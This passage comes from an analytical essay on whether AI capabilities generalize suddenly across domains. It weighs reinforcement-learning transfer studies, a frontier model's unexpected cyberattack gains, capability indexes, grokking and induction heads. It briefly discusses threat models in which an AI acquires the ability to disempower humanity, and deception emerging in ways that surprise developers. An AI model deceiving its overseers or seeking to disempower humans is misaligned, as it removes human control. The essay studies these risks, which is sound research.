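Yang is a single researcher and his largest model has 32 billion weights, so his result isn't conclusive. It is compatible with the jump on HAS. The released models trained on large mixtures of mathematics problems, and Sun and colleagues argue that in such mixtures each of the hardest problems comes up too rarely for the model to make progress on it. Together, the two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can take a model past its earlier limits when developers concentrate on one kind of problem and reward partial success, but that it usually doesn't otherwise.

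*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on language models partway through pre-training raised their scores both with one attempt and with 32, so in that case it widened the range of problems they could solve. Whether that happens depends on the order of the training stages.

Several results agree with the compositional test. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a paper at ICLR 2026, reports that models learned to combine known functions through reinforcement learning, and that the skill carried over to a different task only if they already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary training in next-word prediction on the same data did not have this effect.

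*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (ICML 2026) reports the transfer furthest from the training task. A seven-billion-weight model was trained on puzzles, with no added mathematics problems, and the share of a set of hard mathematics problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Seven of those 20 points came from training on worked puzzle solutions, six from standard reinforcement learning, and seven from a bonus for unusual correct answers. The gain carried over from puzzles to mathematics, but it came in three modest stages, and the model would have seen plenty of mathematics before the puzzles.

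The scores on the original problems date from 2025, when GPT-5 solved some of the medium Manufactoria puzzles and none of the hard ones. On BouncingSim scenes with several balls, its success rate fell from about 80% at the easiest setting to about 10% at medium. Much stronger models have come out since, but nobody seems to have published their scores on the transformative test, so the near-zero result there is known only for a four-billion-weight model from 2025.

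## Does competence spread across domains in large language models, and does it spread suddenly?

In the bouncing-ball experiment, a small language model suddenly improved on new combinations of problems it had practised, but all the problems were of one kind. Claim 1 is about whole fields that developers did not prepare a system for. Only the largest language models could show gains that broad, and their developers publish much less about training than academic researchers do.

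### A skill that Anthropic says it did not train for

Cyberattack is the best place to look because developers report the largest recent gain in a dangerous skill there. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unreported flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

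Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, calls the gain in finding and exploiting such flaws a "step-change". The company attributes it to the model's coding and reasoning skills. Its product page *Claude Project Glasswing* explains that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find the weaknesses in it. Digital Watch's news report *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* relays a stronger statement, that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

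If that is accurate, it is the closest known case of Claim 1 in a working product, because a dangerous ability appeared as a by-product of training for something else. Krakovna and colleagues expect the ability to disempower humanity to arise in the same way.

But Anthropic's explanation also makes the case weaker evidence that competence spreads widely. Finding a security flaw mostly involves reading code and noticing what it does in circumstances its programmers did not consider. A model that has learned to write and repair software has practised most of that. This looks more like level 4 of the five levels, a new combination of learned skills, than level 5, a new domain.

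### What "not trained for" can mean

Claim 1 requires that the model had no tuning for the new domain. Developers could expose a model to computer security in several ways, some of which are consistent with their statement that they did not explicitly train it for cyberattack.

| What the training contained | Example | Does it fit "not explicitly trained"? |
|---|---|---|
| Text about the field | Published accounts of past attacks | Yes |
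| Practice on neighbouring tasks | Rewards for finding and fixing ordinary bugs | Yes |
| Some practice in the field, among much else | A few security puzzles in a large set of programming exercises | Arguable |
| Practice aimed at the field | Rewards for attacks that work | No |

The first row is true of nearly every field, since language models train on a large share of what people have published, so a strict reading of "new domain" would leave almost nothing to test. The second and third rows cause the main difficulty. A gain would be ordinary learning if it came from a few thousand security exercises and a striking generalization if it arose without them, but outsiders would see the same test scores either way.

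Anthropic says it trained the model on a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then did substantial further training. It does not list the tasks on which the model earned rewards. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a post by an outside commentator, offers the opposite explanation as a hypothesis, without direct evidence. It suggests that Mythos was the first model whose developers seriously used reinforcement learning to teach it to invent cyberattacks and defend against them, and that most of the gain came from this stage. The hypothesis is reasonable because an attack usually either works or fails, so a program can score it automatically, and reinforcement learning does best on tasks like that.

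Other developers have trained for this skill openly. SecurityBrief Asia, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, to identify software vulnerabilities. In the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treats it as the company's first launch with "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level that triggers extra safeguards, though it has no definitive evidence that the model reaches that level. The model's cyberattack abilities are not evidence for Claim 1, because OpenAI trained for this skill.

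Anthropic also says in *Claude Opus 4.7*, its announcement of a less capable model a week after Project Glasswing, that it experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities in particular. If cyber skill followed entirely from general coding skill, lowering one without the other would be difficult. Anthropic does not say how well the attempt worked, and Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview across the board, so its lower cyber ability does not show whether the two skills can be separated.

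Disclosure hasn't improved with later models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, lists their training data, training methods, size and design as undisclosed. For now, the claim that a frontier model (one of the most capable available) acquired a dangerous skill without practice depends on its developer's word, and outsiders can neither confirm nor refute it.

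### Did other abilities rise at the same time?

Claim 1a is that capabilities in different domains generalize all at once. The broadest evidence comes from indexes that combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic made its own version for Mythos Preview's system card. Both use item response theory, which places models and tests on a single scale. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty matches its ability, and more on easier ones. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

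A single scale is useful only if scores in different fields tend to rise together, and Anthropic says its trend has been steady enough for a real departure to stand out. However, the method assumes a single scale, so it can't show that one exists. It also estimates a model's position from whichever tests are available. Two models could get the same index even if one had improved a lot at cyberattack and not at all in biology, while the other had improved moderately in both.

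Comparing the general index with one for a single field is more informative. On the general index, according to Anthropic figures quoted in a comment under *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a separate index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimates that the model is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

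Seven months and five months are close, given how wide that interval is, so the cyber gain may have been roughly the size of the general one, as one would expect if it followed from general improvement. This supports Anthropic's account a little, but the two indexes use different tests and measure against different trends, and a true figure of 13 months would count against that account.

Biology fits a common rise less well. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview more capable than its earlier models but effectively similar in the risk it adds for producing known chemical and biological weapons. For novel ones, Anthropic describes the overall picture as similar to the one in its most recent risk report. A model can improve a good deal within one risk category. Still, under Claim 1a we would expect a change in biology comparable to the one in cyberattack, and Anthropic's risk assessment doesn't report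 one.

The model did improve in a neighbouring field, machine-learning research. Outside testers gave it an unpublished research problem whose solution depended on five insights. It rediscovered four, while the previous best Claude model had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement what it found. They noted that the task was unusually easy to check and that the model judged its own ideas poorly.

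Even within cyberattacks, the gain was uneven. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at building attacks, but the evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Among 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so greater effort could explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used program that several AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

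Academic studies of transfer between fields avoid the secrecy problem, since the researchers know what they trained on. The clearest positive result so far is that practice on puzzles improved a model's mathematics, though the model had probably read plenty of mathematics beforehand. The evidence suggests that competence spreads fairly readily to nearby fields, and more weakly or slowly to distant ones.

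### Jumps between releases

A new model may have a skill its predecessor lacked, but comparing the two is a poor way to tell how suddenly it learned that skill, because successive models usually differ in size, data and training methods. Grokking happens within one training run on one dataset, and evidence for Claim 1b likewise has to come from many measurements along a single run.

The overall trend across many releases has been fairly smooth. Epoch AI estimated in one analysis that the best score on its general index had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, and in a more recent one that it had risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

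Anthropic's own trend in model capability steepened with Mythos Preview. The company fitted one straight line to its models before a chosen date and another to those after it. The second slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the first, depending on which of three dates it used. The range is wide because there are very few models, and Anthropic warns that few tests are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. It also says that the measurement can't explain why the trend steepened, although it attributes the gains it can identify to human research and keeps the details confidential.

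thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, a blogger's review of the system card, offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the bend, which is that Mythos is bigger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. A company that trains a larger model should expect to land above a trend of smaller ones. Opus 4.7, which came out shortly afterwards, landed only one point above the old line.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and described Mythos Preview as a step up in cyber performance, which was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

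The most relevant evidence on speed is a comparison of two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found results for an early internal checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through development) and for the version that partners received in April. The early version was about as good at cyberattack as GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that was two to three months ahead of the trend. The April version was much better. So a large gain came late in the development of a single model, when it could already do a great deal.

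Anthropic gave staff its first early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If Epoch AI's early version dates from about then, the gain took weeks, which would be fast for software development but slow compared with the jump in a grokking run. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what training the model went through in between. The gain is consistent with the suspicion that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattack, and equally consistent with more general training that made it better at long, difficult tasks.

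### Do smooth gains lie underneath?

Researchers had earlier debated whether abrupt gains are real. In 2022, Wei and others reported that many abilities appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, replied that year that much of the abruptness comes from how researchers score the answers.

The evidence came from seven tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. As model size increased, the score on each task stayed low and then rose sharply, but the log-likelihood of the correct answer rose smoothly. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer, and it can improve long before the model gets the answer right. Suppose the probability rises tenfold with each larger model, from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1% and then 10%. The log-likelihood rises by the same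 amount each time, while a plot of the probability itself looks flat until the end.

How sharply test scores rise from model to model depends on the test as well as the models. In a hypothetical example, a model's margin on a question is its score for the right answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer, so it answers correctly when the margin is positive. The average margin rises steadily from one model to the next, and individual margins follow a bell curve around that average.

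| Model | Average margin | Accuracy, spread of 0.5 | Accuracy, spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0% | 7% |
| 2 | −2 | 0% | 16% |
| 3 | −1 | 2% | 31% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 98% | 69% |
| 6 | 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 7 | 3 | 100% | 93% |

Steady improvement in a model produces a jump in accuracy when the questions are all about equally hard for it, and a gradual rise when their difficulty varies a lot. Accuracy on a table of modular sums jumps because a network that has learned the rule can solve almost all of them.

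Perez and Nanda concluded that developers may be able to predict dangerous behaviours by tracking the log-likelihood of those behaviours in models too weak to show them. They later narrowed this claim to predicting whether a behaviour will appear, and dropped the suggestion that the method could predict when. One reader objected that we can learn little about the sharp left turn, which is by definition sudden, from a method that can't predict when a change will come. The objection is fair, but a list of expected abilities would still be useful to people who want to test for them.

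The most persistent critic in the comments asked how anyone could predict a jump from a smooth line. The log-likelihood may well have risen just as smoothly on tasks where scores never jumped, and the post does not show those tasks. If so, we can't tell from the smooth lines which abilities are about to appear. Another commenter proposed a test in which forecasters see only the results of smaller models and predict where larger ones will jump. He expected them to succeed, but he agreed that until someone tries it, the evidence shows only that prediction may be possible.

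Log-likelihood can also mislead. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers at first rose together, because larger models assign extremely low probabilities less often. The two probabilities diverged only when training compute reached slightly more than 10²² arithmetic operations. A rising log-likelihood for a deceptive answer might therefore reflect only the model becoming more fluent in general, so a developer would have to compare it with the log-likelihood of honest answers.

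Sometimes the apparent jump depends on the prompt. A 2022 study by Suzgun and others retested Google's PaLM models on hard BIG-Bench tasks, prompting them to write out their reasoning first. On a task called Web of Lies, models of every size had scored about 50%, the same as guessing. With the new prompts, accuracy rose from about 45% in the smallest model to about 100% in the largest. The ability had been growing with size, but it didn't show up with the standard prompt. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar route to a sudden gain, in which a model already has the skills but can't use them until it gains one missing piece.

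### Whether a smooth curve means smooth learning

The change inside a model may be abrupt even when measurements of the model change smoothly. The critic's main example was the induction head, a circuit that language models use to continue patterns they have already seen. When the text contains "Dursley" and later reaches the letter D, an induction head finds the earlier D and predicts that whatever followed it will come next. In the version that Nanda describes, the circuit has two parts, neither of which is much use alone. One records which piece of text came before each position, and the other uses that record to find the match.

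Researchers at Anthropic found that induction heads form during a short period of training, and that the model's ability to learn from its prompt improves sharply at the same time. The overall loss shows only a small bump. The critic took this as proof that a nearly smooth loss curve can hide an abrupt internal change.

The commenter who expected the forecasts to succeed replied that the induction head would look abrupt by either measure, loss or accuracy, on text where it helps. The jump is hard to see in the overall curve because such text is a small part of the total. But on the seven BIG-Bench tasks, the smooth and jagged measures came from the same questions, so a single gradual improvement is the natural explanation for both. This seems right for those tasks, but developers would still need to know which questions to ask about an ability they haven't thought of.

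He also expected broad abilities to develop more smoothly than narrow ones, because combining more skills averages out the jumps in each. He guessed that deception would develop more gradually than any of the BIG-Bench tasks, but that it could still surprise people who weren't careful. Nanda was less relaxed and expected phase transitions to matter a great deal. He considered his work on modular addition fairly strong evidence that they come from circuits forming, but thought it far from obvious that a behaviour as sophisticated as deception would come from a single circuit rather than many.

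For Claim 1b, the number of circuits probably matters more than whether any one of them forms abruptly. If good work in biology depends on thousands of circuits, each could appear suddenly while competence in the field rises over months.

### The conjecture of many small transitions

In the original write-up of the addition study, Nanda and Tom Lieberum conjectured that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt transitions. For example, a model might form 1,000 circuits, each accounting for 0.1% of the total fall in loss and taking 1% of the training run to form. If their starting times are spread evenly, about ten are forming at any moment, so the loss falls at a nearly constant rate and no single transition is noticeable.

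Their best evidence came from small tasks. In one, a network read a list of numbers, exactly one of which was 10 or more, and had to repeat that number at the end. There were ten such numbers, so the network had to learn ten small associations, and it learned each one separately and abruptly. Induction heads are evidence from real language models, but they are one circuit among many. Nanda called the conjecture speculative.

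If the conjecture is true, grokking resembles ordinary learning in large models more than it first appears to. This partly supports the analogy, since circuits would form abruptly in systems with wide competence. But it also counts against Claim 1a, because circuits of different difficulty and usefulness form at different times, so abilities in different fields would appear one after another. A single circuit could change everything at once only if most fields depended on it.

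Induction heads come closer to that than anything else in this literature. The pattern they follow doesn't depend on the subject, so one circuit helps with both a surname in a novel and a variable name in a program. In that narrow sense, a single transition improves performance across domains at once, which is a small-scale version of Claims 1a and 1b. However, the model only gets better at using text already in its context. Being able to continue a repeated pattern doesn't make it a competent chemist, and its overall loss shows how little of its performance depends on that skill alone.

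Grokking in the narrow sense also needs a delay, which is harder to find in a language model because it sees most of its text once. Discussing his results, Nanda suggested that grokking might still occur in places. A network groks when it has slightly more data than a critical amount, and he expected that amount to vary greatly from circuit to circuit. The data for a common spelling pattern would far exceed it from the start, while the data for a rule that applies to a few hundred sentences in the whole training set might stay close to it for a long time. So a large model might grok many small things at different times rather than everything together.

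The most direct test of this is Li's study of pretraining, in which measures taken from the training data tracked the model's results on other tasks. This suggests that models also move from memorization to generalization outside toy problems, and that developers could follow the change. But a signal that rises with performance on ordinary benchmarks doesn't show that the model can work in a field its training text didn't cover, which would need a separate test.

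### What human evolution is evidence of

Neither the frontier models nor the pretraining studies show competence spreading to all fields at once. Soares's main reason to expect it is still how quickly humans surpassed other animals. Quintin Pope accepts that this happened but argues that its cause has no counterpart in AI training.

Pope argues that almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only slight changes in the species' genes survive. Humans began to pass some of what they learned to the next generation, which gave them access to a huge supply of learning that had previously been lost. He estimates the size of that supply as follows.

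1. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years, that is about 1.2 billion updates, whereas evolution makes one.
2. Suppose only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture that later generations inherit.
3. Culture then still accumulates about 100,000 times as much per generation as evolution does.

The jump was so sharp because nearly everything individuals learned in their lifetimes had been going to waste. Pope says AI development has no waste on that scale, because developers use most of their computing power to train one large model instead of dividing it among millions of short-lived learners. Reusing the computation that went into earlier models wouldn't add much either, because each generation uses several times more than the last. If each model takes ten times the computation of its predecessor, all the earlier ones together total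 about 11% of the newest.

Pope's view of breadth also bears on Claim 1. He argues that humans became competent in so many fields by building up knowledge in each one through the long process of science. So he sees no reason to expect an AI to become sharply more general unless its training data broadens to match. If Anthropic's account is right and Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from coding, the skill still rested on a lot of closely related data, as Pope would expect. If the suspicion about direct training is right, the case fits his view even better.

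He still thinks AI could advance very fast, by two routes. AI systems could speed up AI research, or they could master a field by collecting new data in it. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and to leave time for experiments. A survey by Anthropic gives some evidence on the first route. Its technical staff estimated, on average, that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Because research also depends on computing power, the company estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast.

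Pope's argument convincingly explains why the human jump was so large, but it is less clear that AI has no similar jump ahead. Byrnes's point that the models of early 2025 could not correct their permanent knowledge suggests how one could happen. A model may work out something new during a long task, but its weights are the same when the task ends. Developers recover some of this learning by training later models on the output of earlier ones, as Anthropic did with synthetic data, but much of it is probably lost, as an animal's learning was lost when it died. A system that could keep what it learned from millions of simultaneous tasks would use learning that current training mostly discards.

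The size of that supply depends on how much of a model's daily work teaches it anything worth keeping. If most of that work repeats what the model already knew, recovering the lessons would change little. Pope's second route, in which AI systems gather their own data, is nearly the same mechanism, and he expects it to produce rapid progress in one field at a time. Soares would have to show that lessons from one field carry over to the others. The modular arithmetic experiments provide no evidence of this, and frontier models provide only a little.
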